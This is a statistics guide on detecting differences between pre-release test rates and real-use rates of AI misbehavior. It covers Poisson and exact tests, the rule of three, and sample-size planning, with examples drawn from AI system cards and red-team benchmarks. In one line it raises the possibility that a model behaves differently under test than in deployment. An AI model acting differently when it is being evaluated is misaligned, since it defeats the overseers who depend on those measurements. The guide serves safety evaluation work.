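# Statistical power for detecting differences between laboratory and field rates of AI misbehavior

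## What is being compared, and what it means to miss a difference

An AI developer can measure how often a model misbehaves before and after release. Before release, staff test the model and count the outputs that break a rule, such as harassing language or a false claim to have finished a task. After release, they can count the same kinds of outputs in a sample of real conversations. The two rates rarely match exactly. Statistical power analysis estimates how large a real difference could go undetected in such data, which matters especially here because many serious misbehaviors are rare.

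Suppose a developer finds two misbehaviors in a test of 10,000 trials, and 90 in a sample of 200,000 real conversations. That is 20 per 100,000 in the test and 45 per 100,000 in use, so the model seems to misbehave more than twice as often in use. But if the true rate were 45 per 100,000 in both places, a test of 10,000 trials would contain 4.5 events on average, and it would contain two or fewer about 17% of the time. The data do not show that the rates differ. They do not show that the rates agree either. (The case is invented. The calculations on it are own calculations, which assume independent trials and, except where noted, treat the field rate as known exactly.)

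### Basic terms

The laboratory rate is the share of test trials in which a model shows a defined misbehavior under stated conditions. The field rate is the share of real uses in which the deployed model shows the same misbehavior. Exposure is the number of trials, conversations or agent runs in which the misbehavior could have occurred and been counted. An agent run is a task that a model carries out in many steps with software tools. The expected count is the average number of events the data would contain, and equals exposure multiplied by the true rate. The rate ratio, R, is the field rate divided by the laboratory rate, and its observed value in the opening case is 2.25.

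An observed rate estimates a true rate, the share of trials that would show misbehavior if an unlimited number were run under the same conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of safety testing on this distinction. Although 45 is larger than 20, those figures describe two samples, and concluding that the model misbehaves more in use needs more support because it is an inference about the two true rates.

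### Why the number of events matters more than the number of trials

If each of n trials has the same probability p of misbehavior, and no trial affects another, the number of events follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

When n is large and p is small, the fraction in front is close to n^k / k!, and the last factor is close to e^(−np). Writing λ for the expected count np gives the Poisson distribution:

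P(k) ≈ e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The Poisson approximation is very good at these rates. For 10,000 trials at 20 per 100,000, the expected number of events, λ, is 2. The probability of no events is 0.13531 under the binomial formula and 0.13534 under the Poisson formula.

The Poisson formula depends only on the expected count, λ. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count typically differs from λ by about √λ, a relative error of about 1/√λ. That is 71% for a count of two and 11% for a count of 90. In the opening case, the exact 95% interval is 2.4 to 72 per 100,000 for the laboratory rate and 36 to 55 per 100,000 for the field rate, so the field interval lies entirely inside the laboratory one.

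More field conversations would hardly reduce the uncertainty in R. The squared relative errors of the two rates add in their ratio. Here they are 1/2 for the laboratory and 1/90 for the field, so about 98% of the uncertainty comes from the laboratory count. The developer needs more laboratory events, which means many more trials. Real data can be even less informative, because one user may provoke the same failure many times. Counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which is called overdispersion.

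### Errors, power and the minimum detectable ratio

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, for instance that R = 1. The analyst works out which counts would be surprising if the null hypothesis were true, and declares a difference only if the observed count is one of them. Declaring a difference when none exists is a type I error. The significance level, usually 5%, is the highest probability of a type I error that the analyst will accept. Missing a real difference is a type II error. Power is the probability of declaring a difference when one of a stated size exists, so it equals one minus the probability of a type II error.

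In the opening case, the field rate is 45 per 100,000. With a 5% test split equally between the two directions, the difference would be significant only if the laboratory count were zero or at least ten. If the laboratory rate were also 45 per 100,000, the count would be zero in 1.1% of repetitions and at least ten in 1.7%. The probability of a type I error is therefore 2.8%, which is below the permitted 5% because counts are whole numbers.

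If the true laboratory rate is 20 per 100,000, the two rates differ by a factor of 2.25. A count of zero would then occur in 13.5% of repetitions, and a count of ten or more would almost never occur. Power is therefore about 14%, so the developer would miss the difference roughly six times in seven.

Power rises as the true ratio grows. In the table, the laboratory rate stays at 20 per 100,000 while the field rate rises (own calculation, same test).

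| True R | Field rate per 100,000 | Highest laboratory count that would show the field rate to be higher | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 45 | 0 | 14% |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 80 | 2 | 68% |
| 4.4 | 88 | 3 | 86% |

The minimum detectable ratio is the smallest R above 1 that a pair of samples would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Here it is about 4.4, and random variation in the field count pushes it slightly higher. A developer who reported "no significant difference" from samples of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting a field rate three times the laboratory rate.

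### When the count is zero

Many safety tests end without a single event. The observed rate is then zero, but the true rate need not be. To find an upper bound, the analyst looks for the rate at which n clean trials in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate when no events occur in n independent trials. If no events occur in 10,000 trials, the upper bound is about 30 per 100,000.

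The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use it when they read or claim a complication rate of zero in a sample of more than 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

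The bound is an upper limit on the rate and a poor estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes what happens when the bound is used as an estimate. Regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, which can make them look more common than they are.

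Setting an upper bound on one rate also takes much less data than comparing two rates. By Kaur's figures, if the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the probability of seeing no misbehavior below 5%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts in each of two samples, even with a one-sided test.

### Adversarial tests and representative tests

R = 1 is not always the right null hypothesis. It depends on how the developer chose the prompts.

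Adversarial tests use prompts written or selected to provoke misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, includes an adversarial test built from difficult real conversations, around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. GPT-5.5 produced disallowed output in 17.8% of the harassment cases. OpenAI also regenerated the last reply in a broad sample of ordinary conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break the harassment policy. The adversarial figure is about 320 times the ordinary one (own calculation). OpenAI writes in the same document that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic, so the gap is not a failed prediction.

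Testing R = 1 with such data is close to pointless, because a moderate sample would be enough to reject it and would only confirm that the prompts were hard. The hypothesis worth testing is R = R0, where R0 is the ratio the developer predicted in advance.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports adversarial failure rates next to rates in real ChatGPT traffic. The figures below are for GPT-5.4, and the last column is this report's own calculation.

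| Category | Failures on adversarial prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 turns | Adversarial rate divided by field rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

No single R0 could cover all of these. For extremism the adversarial test found nothing, while the same misbehavior did occur in use.

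Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each category, log q = α log x + β, where x is the adversarial failure rate and q is the field rate. They fitted each line to three earlier models and used it to predict the field rate of GPT-5.4. For harassment, the predicted rate was 47.6 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 63.4, so R was 1.3 times R0. For sexual content, R was twice R0. For non-violent wrongdoing, the predicted rate was 0.7 and the observed rate was 11.4, a factor of about 16 (own calculations). A two-parameter line fitted to three data points is a weak basis for a prediction, and an analyst who treats the resulting R0 as exact will declare too many differences.

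Adversarial scores were not much better at showing the direction of change. In 13 cases, the field rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the scores showed the correct direction in seven of them.

Kaur also points out that a clean result on an adversarial test limits the misbehavior rate only on the kind of prompts in the test. A model might fail on a type of request that users send constantly but the test almost never contains. Without an assumption that links the test prompts to those in the field, even a very large clean test puts no upper bound on the field rate. Kaur compared the wording of two public adversarial sets with that of 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the sets had an average similarity of 0.18, against 0.057 between the sets and the real queries. However, those queries came from ordinary use, and the adversarial sets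 may well be more similar to real attacks.

Representative tests sample ordinary use. The main example is deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate its field rates. If the prompts match what users will send, the laboratory and field rates should agree, so R = 1 is a sensible null hypothesis. A departure from 1 means that usage has shifted, that the test setting differs from the real one in a way that matters, or that the model behaves differently under test.

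Representative tests are poor at detecting rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarizes work by Williams and colleagues, puts the limit of the company's method at about one event in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one event on average, with a 37% chance of containing none (own calculation). Developers keep adversarial tests for this reason, even though the rates from those tests are hard to translate into field rates.

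### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference between two rates is evidence about the model only if both rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would make the difference more statistically significant but wouldn't make the comparison valid. Four things have to match before laboratory and field rates can be compared.

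The first is the definition of the event. A rule that also covers borderline outputs produces a higher rate from the same model.

The unit of exposure has to match too. Suppose that in the opening case a laboratory trial was a single response, while a field conversation held 2.25 responses on average. A model with an unchanging rate of 20 per 100,000 responses would then misbehave in about 45 of every 100,000 conversations, and the whole difference would come from the choice of unit. Kaur found a real example in the model card for Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported a harmful result for four prompts, or 1.2%. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, or 0.24% to 1.2% (own calculation). Users receive responses, so the unreported rate per response is the one to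 compare with the field. The choice of unit can also change the formula. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, another paper on drug safety, recommends binomial probabilities when the denominator is a number of patients and Poisson probabilities when it is patient-years.

Both samples also need the same grader, the model or person that labels each output as misbehavior or not. Williams and colleagues finalized their grading instructions before looking at the field data and applied the same instructions to both samples. They also had to recompute GPT-5's older adversarial scores because OpenAI had since changed its graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that changes in policies, graders and datasets generally rule out direct comparison with scores from earlier cards. A shared grader removes one source of false differences, but it can still make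 more mistakes in one setting than in the other.

Last, the model version and the instructions and filters around it must be the same. OpenAI's 0.056% estimate for GPT-5.5 covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in actual use because other safeguards also block disallowed replies. A count of the replies users saw could therefore give an R below 1 even if the model behaved exactly as it had in the test.

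## Tests for comparing two rare counts

The calculations so far treated the field rate as known exactly. In practice, both counts vary by chance, and the analyst does not know the rate the two samples would share if R were 1. The tests below differ mainly in how they handle that unknown rate.

### The conditional test

Przyborowski and Wilenski published the usual test for comparing two Poisson counts in 1940. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) describes it as by far the most common. The test treats the total number of events as fixed and uses only how those events divide between the two samples.

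Let n_L and n_F be the laboratory and field exposures, p the laboratory rate, and R0 the ratio under the null hypothesis. The expected counts are then n_L p and R0 n_F p, and the laboratory's share of the expected total is

q0 = n_L p / (n_L p + R0 n_F p) = n_L / (n_L + R0 n_F)

The unknown rate p cancels. If there are k events in total, the laboratory count follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability q0. The test has four steps:

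1. Add the two counts to get k.
2. Calculate q0 from the exposures and R0.
3. Add the binomial probabilities of the observed laboratory count and all lower counts. Do the same for the observed count and all higher counts.
4. Double the smaller of the two sums. The result is the two-sided p-value (or 1, if doubling gives more than 1).

*Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) gives an example with 2 events in an exposure of 17,877 and 9 events in an exposure of 16,660. Suppose the first sample came from the laboratory and the second from the field, so the observed R is 4.83. The test of R0 = 1 uses k = 11 and q0 = 17,877 / 34,537 = 0.5176. If the rates were equal, the expected laboratory count would be about 5.7 of the 11 events, but the observed count is 2.

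| Laboratory count | Binomial probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4824^11 | 0.00033 |
| 1 | 11 × 0.5176 × 0.4824^10 | 0.00388 |
| 2 | 55 × 0.5176^2 × 0.4824^9 | 0.02084 |
| Sum | | 0.02505 |

Doubling the sum before rounding gives Fay's published p-value of 0.05011, which just misses significance at the 5% level.

The same steps apply to the opening case of 2 events in 10,000 laboratory trials and 90 in 200,000 field conversations. Here k = 92 and q0 = 1/21, so if the rates were equal, the expected number of laboratory events would be 4.4. The two-sided p-value is 0.36 (own calculation).

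R0 need not be 1, which matters for adversarial tests. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Gu, Ng and colleagues) uses data on breast cancer in women treated for tuberculosis. There were 41 cases in 28,010 person-years among women examined with X-ray fluoroscopy and 15 cases in 19,017 person-years among the others, a rate ratio of 1.86. A one-sided conditional test of R0 = 1.5 gives p = 0.29. *Asymptotic and Exact Two-Sample Poisson Tests* (Liu and Hsueh, 2010) tests R0 = 1 on the same data by several methods, with all p-values below 0.02. The data therefore support a higher rate in the exposed group, but not a rate more than 1.5 times as high.

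### An exact interval for the rate ratio

A 95% confidence interval for R contains every R0 that the test does not reject at the 5% level. The analyst can find it without trying each value. The standard exact interval for a binomial share, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives limits for the laboratory's share q, and each limit converts to a ratio:

R = (n_L / n_F) × (1 − q) / q

For 2 events out of 11, the limits for q are 0.0228 and 0.5178. In Fay's example, these limits give an interval for R from 0.9995 to 45.9. In the opening case, the interval for R runs from 0.61 to 18.9 (own calculation). That interval is more informative than the p-value of 0.36 because it shows that the data are compatible with a field rate well below the laboratory rate and with one almost nineteen times as high.

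Software does not always pair a p-value with the matching confidence interval. Fay reran the example with the second exposure changed slightly to 16,674. His function gave p = 0.0503 and the standard binomial test in R gave p = 0.033, although both 95% intervals included a ratio of 1. R's test adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one, instead of doubling one tail. Fay calls this definition valid, but it can give a p-value below 0.05 when the 95% interval includes 1.

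### Why the conditional test is conservative

A test is conservative if its true probability of a type I error is below the stated level. The conditional test is conservative because k events can divide between the two settings in only a few ways. With equal exposures and five events in total, the most extreme division is 0 against 5, which has a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. A 5% test can therefore never reject with five events or fewer. With seven events, it rejects only if all seven occur in the same setting, so its true probability of a type I error is 1.6%.

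If the test's type I error is below 5% at one total count, the analyst cannot compensate by rejecting more often at another, so the overall error is also below 5%. With an expected count of three in each sample, the true type I error of the two-sided test is only about 1.2% (own calculation). A test that rejects this rarely when the rates are equal also misses more real differences.

*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) reviews the dispute among statisticians over whether this is a fault. Frank Yates argued that the total number of events carries almost no information about whether the rates differ, so an analyst should condition on it. He also thought that the power comparison relied too heavily on a fixed 5% threshold, and that researchers should report p-values instead of decisions to accept or reject. This second argument is weaker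 for a developer who must decide in advance how many trials to run, because that number depends on the power of the planned rule.

### Less conservative tests

The mid-p test makes the smallest change, counting only half the probability of the observed outcome plus the full probability of more extreme ones. In Fay's example, the one-sided sum falls from 0.0251 to 0.0146, and the two-sided p-value from 0.050 to 0.029. With equal exposures and an expected count of three in each sample, the true type I error rises from 1.2% to about 3.0% (own calculations). This error is no longer guaranteed to stay at or below 5% in every case.

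The E-test of Krishnamoorthy and Thomson does not fix the total. It estimates the shared rate from the data, which is where the E comes from. For R0 = 1, the analyst first calculates a standardized difference between the observed rates:

T = (x_F / n_F − x_L / n_L) / √(x_F / n_F² + x_L / n_L²)

where x_L and x_F are the observed counts. The pooled rate, (x_L + x_F) / (n_L + n_F), then serves as the true rate in both samples. The p-value is the total Poisson probability of all pairs of counts that would give a T at least as far from zero. Since the total can now vary, many more outcomes are possible and the p-value moves in finer steps.

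In Przyborowski and Wilenski's example, a buyer of clover seed finds no weed seeds in a sample taken before shipping and three in an equal sample taken on arrival. The conditional test gives p = 0.25 and the E-test gives p = 0.088. For counts of 2 and 6, the conditional test gives p = 0.29 and the E-test gives p = 0.17.

Gu and colleagues compare these methods with several that rely on large-sample approximations. Each of these depends on the relative exposure, ρ = R0 n_F / n_L.

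- The Wald test divides x_F − ρ x_L by √(x_F + ρ² x_L), a standard error based on the two separate counts.
- The score test divides the same difference by √(ρ(x_F + x_L)), which is the standard error if the null hypothesis is true.
- The square-root test uses 2[√(x_F + 3/8) − √(ρ(x_L + 3/8))] / √(1 + ρ). Taking square roots makes the variance of a Poisson count nearly constant.
- The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are under the best-fitting pair of rates with how probable they are under the best-fitting pair that satisfies R = R0.

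The analyst compares the first three statistics with a standard normal distribution and the last with a chi-squared distribution. The tests give quite different p-values for Fay's example (own calculations, except for the conditional test).

| Test | Two-sided p-value for 2 in 17,877 against 9 in 16,660 |
|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.050 |
| Mid-p | 0.029 |
| Score | 0.026 |
| E-test, with the score statistic in place of T | 0.024 |
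| Square-root | 0.024 |
| Likelihood-ratio | 0.021 |

Fay picked these counts to sit on the 5% boundary, so the disagreement matters more than usual. But an analyst who chose the test after seeing the counts could report either result, so the plan for the comparison should specify the test.

### Error rates and power in simulations

Gu and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of counts for each of many settings of the rates and exposures, and recorded how often a one-sided 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis. The table shows the percentage of settings with a simulated error rate of 4% or less, and the percentage with 6% or more. Each column covers 50 settings.

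| Test | ρ = 1/4: too low / too high | ρ = 1: too low / too high | ρ = 3: too low / too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 94 / 0 | 66 / 0 | 60 / 0 |
| Mid-p | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| E-test (five versions) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Square-root | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Likelihood-ratio | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Score | 0 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Wald | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 74 |

The Wald test is unsuitable when the exposures differ. The likelihood-ratio test had the highest power, but Gu and colleagues advise caution with it because its type I error rate was between 5% and 6% in most settings where ρ was 1 or more. They recommend the square-root test when ρ is above 1, which covers a field sample larger than the laboratory one. Otherwise, they recommend two versions of the E-test.

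The conditional test needs moderately more data than the mid-p test or the E-test. In one of their examples, with a fourfold difference in rates and 90% power, it needs an exposure of 7,260 in the group with the lower rate, about 10% more than the 6,580 the mid-p test needs. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found that detecting a rate of 1.5 against 0.5 with 80% power takes 14 units of exposure in each sample with the conditional test and 12 with the E-test. For 10 against 8, where the counts are in the hundreds, the numbers are 29 and 28. Their table also contains much larger savings, such as 30 units instead of 91, but those come from tests of whether one rate exceeds the other by more than a fixed amount, not whether R differs from R0.

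Liu and Hsueh note that the E-test is not guaranteed to keep its false positive rate below 5%. They calculate the exact rate for samples whose sizes differ by a factor of up to 5/3, and the highest value in their tables is 5.02%. They also examine a method by Berger and Boos that does have this guarantee. It finds the largest p-value over a confidence interval for the shared rate, then adds the small probability that the interval excludes the true rate. The guarantee can reduce power. With expected counts of 7.8 and 3 and a rate ratio of 4.3, the E-test had 74% power and the guaranteed method had 68%.

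None of these simulations covers a field sample many times larger than the laboratory sample. The largest ρ that Gu and colleagues tried was 3, but ρ is 20 in the opening case.

### Unconditional tests for proportions

The tests above treat the counts as Poisson. When the laboratory test has only a few hundred trials and a rate of several percent, the binomial distribution is more accurate. Fisher's exact test is the binomial counterpart of the conditional test. Both tests fix the total number of events and are conservative.

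Unconditional tests let the total count vary but still keep the false positive rate at or below the chosen level. The analyst ranks all possible pairs of counts by how strongly they suggest a difference, then calculates the probability of a pair ranked at least as high as the observed one if the two rates are equal. That probability depends on the shared rate, so the test uses the largest value over all possible shared rates. George Barnard proposed this approach in the 1940s, but his ranking is built up one pair at a time and is slow to compute. Boschloo's test ranks the pairs by their p-values in Fisher's test, and it is never less powerful than Fisher's test.

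*An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (Baas, Racah and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact power for one-sided tests at the 2.5% level. It compares Fisher's test with a guaranteed mid-p test, which uses the Berger and Boos method, and with a new test built by computer search to maximize average power.

| Trials in each sample | True rates | Fisher | Guaranteed mid-p | New test |
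|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 1% and 7% | 70.3% | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| 60 and 240 | 1% and 10% | 70.6% | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| 240 and 60 | 1% and 9% | 72.1% | 79.9% | 80.2% |

Most of the gain in power comes from replacing Fisher's test, and the choice of replacement matters rather little. In a Merck trial, 8 of 148 participants in one group and 1 of 132 in the other developed a rash. Fisher's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.027, while the unconditional tests gave 0.013 or 0.014.

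However, the choice of ranking affects power. Fay and Hunsberger compared rankings for 20 trials per sample and true rates of 40% and 80%. Ranking by a good statistic gave 73% power, while ranking by the estimated ratio gave almost none. They recommend ranking by the mid-p value when the analyst wants a test of the ratio with a guaranteed limit on its error rate, and the ordinary mid-p test when that guarantee is not vital. They cite a large set of calculations in which the mid-p test's error rate was at or below 5% in roughly 90–95% of settings.

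Baas and colleagues recommend their new test for up to 300 trials in total. Beyond that, it takes too long to compute, and they prefer the ordinary mid-p test if a slight excess of type I errors is acceptable. Safety tests often have thousands of trials, so following this advice usually means using the mid-p test.

### When the laboratory test finds nothing

If the laboratory count is zero and the field count is x, the conditional test reduces to one term. For R0 = 1, the one-sided p-value is the probability that all x events fall in the field sample:

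p = [n_F / (n_L + n_F)]^x

With equal exposures, this probability is (1/2)^x for x field events. Four events give 0.0625 and five give 0.031, so the developer needs five to conclude that the field rate is higher. The required number rises quickly as the field sample grows relative to the laboratory sample, because most events would then occur in the field even if the two rates were equal. The table assumes 10,000 laboratory trials with no misbehavior (own calculation).

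| Field exposure divided by laboratory exposure | Field events needed, one-sided 5% | Field events needed, two-sided 5% | Field rate at the one-sided limit, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 17 | 21 | 34 |
| 10 | 32 | 39 | 32 |
| 20 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| 100 | 302 | 371 | 30 |

As the number of field conversations grows, the number of events required to show a higher field rate rises, but the required field rate falls towards 30 per 100,000. This is the rule-of-three upper bound for a laboratory test with no misbehavior in 10,000 trials. If the true field rate is below this bound (3/n_L, where n_L is the number of laboratory trials), collecting more conversations will not usually show that it exceeds the laboratory rate.

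The exact interval has no upper limit in this case, since the laboratory rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. Its one-sided 95% lower limit is

R_low = (n_L / n_F) × 0.05^(1/x) / (1 − 0.05^(1/x))

If the opening case had 0 laboratory events instead of 2 and the same 90 field events, the p-value would be 0.012 and the lower limit for R would be 1.48 (own calculation).

The approximate tests can fail badly here. Suppose again that the laboratory test finds no events and that the field sample is 20 times larger. The next table shows how many field events it takes for each one-sided 5% test to give a significantly higher field rate. The last column gives the probability that none of that many events would come from the laboratory if the rates were equal (own calculation).

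| Test | Field events needed | Probability of no laboratory events if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 3 | 86% |
| Likelihood-ratio | 28 | 26% |
| Square-root | 42 | 13% |
| E-test, with the score statistic | 44 | 12% |
| Mid-p | 48 | 10% |
| Score | 55 | 7% |
| Conditional | 62 | 5% |

The Wald test would indicate a difference after three events in 200,000 conversations, although at that rate a laboratory test of 10,000 trials would most likely be clean anyway. The last column is not the overall error rate, because the field count also has to reach the threshold. Even so, the likelihood-ratio test has a type I error rate of about 16% at an expected laboratory count of 1.7. The E-test reaches 6.7% at an expected count of 2.5, and the mid-p test about 5.5% at 2.7 (own calculations). The good results Gu and colleagues report for the likelihood-ratio test do not hold for samples this unequal.

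The opposite case needs far fewer events. If the field sample is 20 times larger and contains no events, a single laboratory event gives a one-sided p-value for a lower field rate of 1/21, or 0.048. If both counts are zero, the data contain no information about R. Fay and Hunsberger point out that two zeros are likely whether the true ratio is 100 or 1/100, provided both rates are very small, and they set the p-value to 1.

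### Choosing a test

How much the choice of test matters depends on the smaller count, which is usually the laboratory one. The boundaries in this guide are rough judgments based on the results above.

| Smaller count | Suitable test | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Conditional test, with a one-sided limit for R | Wald and likelihood-ratio tests |
| 1 to 5 | Conditional test if a false alarm would be costly, otherwise mid-p | Wald test; likelihood-ratio test if exposures are very unequal |
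| 6 to 20 | Mid-p test; E-test or square-root test if exposures differ by no more than a factor of three | Wald test with unequal exposures |
| Above 20 | Almost any of the tests | Wald test with very unequal exposures |

When there are at most a few hundred trials in total, an unconditional binomial test is better than Fisher's exact test at any count. At larger counts the tests agree closely. For example, Gu and colleagues reanalyzed a heart disease study with 30 and 60 cases and similar exposures, and thirteen versions of the tests gave p-values between 0.0002 and 0.0004.

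Free software covers all of these methods. The Python library statsmodels includes the Poisson tests, and its E-test function accepts null ratios other than 1. *Unconditional Exact Tests in the exact2x2 R package* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2026) documents a function for unconditional binomial tests, with options for mid-p values and the Berger and Boos method.

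## How many events are needed to detect a given ratio

Before running trials, a developer can estimate how small a difference the planned samples would detect. A short formula gives an initial estimate from the two expected event counts and the ratio of interest. It works well when both counts are moderate but poorly when either is very small.

### The planning formula

Let X_L and X_F be the observed laboratory and field counts. Their expected values are m_L = n_L p and m_F = R n_F p, with p, n_L and n_F defined as before. The estimated ratio is

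R̂ = (X_F / n_F) / (X_L / n_L)

The derivation uses the logarithm of this ratio, because a sum of two independent errors is easier to handle than a quotient.

1. A count X with mean m is usually fairly close to m, so ln X ≈ ln m + (X − m)/m. The variance of a Poisson count is m, so the variance of ln X is about m/m², or 1/m.
2. ln R̂ equals ln X_F − ln X_L plus a constant. The counts are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of ln R̂ is S = √(1/m_L + 1/m_F).
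3. The test declares a difference if ln R̂ is more than z_α/2 × S away from zero. Here α is the significance level, and z_α/2 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. For a two-sided 5% test it is 1.96.
4. If the true ratio is R, then ln R̂ varies around ln R with standard deviation S. For a power of 1 − β, ln R has to lie z_β × S beyond the threshold in step 3. Here β is the probability of a type II error, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power.

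Steps 3 and 4 together give ln R = (z_α/2 + z_β) × S. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the planning formula:

1/m_L + 1/m_F = (ln R)² / (z_α/2 + z_β)²

For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the denominator on the right is 2.80², or 7.85. Gu and colleagues derive the one-sided version, which replaces z_α/2 with z_α. It also allows a null ratio R0 other than 1 by replacing ln R with ln(R/R0).

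If k is the field exposure divided by the laboratory exposure, then m_F = kR × m_L, and the formula gives the required laboratory count directly:

m_L = 7.85 × (1 + 1/(kR)) / (ln R)²

The next table shows the expected counts for five ratios (own calculation).

| R | Equal exposures: laboratory events | Equal exposures: field events | Field exposure 5 times larger: laboratory events | Unlimited field data: laboratory events |
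|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79.6 | 119.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 49.0 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 26.0 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 18.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 16.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Small ratios take more events to detect because the required count depends inversely on the square of ln R. With equal exposures, detecting a ratio of 1.5 takes about three times as many laboratory events as detecting a ratio of 2, and about nine times as many as detecting a ratio of 3.

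Each cell below gives two expected counts, the first for equal exposures and the second for unlimited field data (own calculation). Dividing an expected count by the laboratory rate gives the number of trials.

| R | Laboratory rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79,600 / 47,700 | 796,000 / 477,000 | 8.0 million / 4.8 million | 80 million / 48 million |
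| 2 | 24,500 / 16,300 | 245,000 / 163,000 | 2.5 million / 1.6 million | 25 million / 16 million |
| 3 | 8,700 / 6,500 | 87,000 / 65,000 | 870,000 / 650,000 | 8.7 million / 6.5 million |
| 5 | 3,600 / 3,000 | 36,000 / 30,000 | 360,000 / 300,000 | 3.6 million / 3.0 million |
| 10 | 1,600 / 1,500 | 16,000 / 15,000 | 160,000 / 150,000 | 1.6 million / 1.5 million |

For a misbehavior with a laboratory rate of 1 in 1,000, a few tens of thousands of trials are enough to detect a doubling in the field. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, detecting a doubling takes at least 16 million trials, even if the developer has counted every conversation in the field.

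### The smaller count sets the limit

Since 1/m_L and 1/m_F add, the smaller count contributes the larger share of the uncertainty. When field data are unlimited, 1/m_F disappears and the minimum detectable ratio is

R_min = e^(2.80 / √m_L)

The required laboratory count has a minimum that no amount of field data can lower. Under the formula for m_L, once the field sample's expected count is ten times the laboratory's, even unlimited further field conversations would cut the required laboratory count by only 9%.

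The table below gives the minimum detectable ratio for nine pairs of exposures when the laboratory rate is 1 in 10,000 (own calculation with the planning formula).

| Laboratory trials | 100,000 field conversations | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| 10 million | 1.9 | 1.30 | 1.13 |

With 100,000 laboratory trials, the expected number of laboratory events is 10, and a hundredfold increase in field conversations lowers the detectable ratio only from 2.8 to 2.4. With 1 million field conversations, increasing the laboratory trials from 100,000 to 1 million lowers the detectable ratio from 2.5 to 1.44.

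The left-hand column shows the reverse case. With only 100,000 conversations, the field sample would contain about 20 events at a ratio of 2. Going from 1 million laboratory trials to 10 million then makes almost no difference, so the developer should score more conversations instead.

The opening case, with an expected laboratory count of 2, is typical of the first row. The planning formula gives it a minimum detectable ratio of 7.30 with 200,000 field conversations and 7.25 with an unlimited number. Ten times as many laboratory trials would lower the ratio to about 2.0. However, the earlier exact calculation for this case gave 4.4, so the formula is inaccurate for a count this small.

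### Where the formula fails

Gu and colleagues compared the counts from their version of the formula with those the conditional and mid-p tests require. The figures below are expected counts in the group with the lower rate, here the laboratory, for a true ratio of 2, a one-sided 5% test and 90% power.

| Field exposure divided by laboratory exposure | Planning formula | Conditional test | Mid-p test |
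|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 53 | 65 | 62 |
| 1/2 | 35 | 40 | 37 |
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 22 | 21 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 19 |

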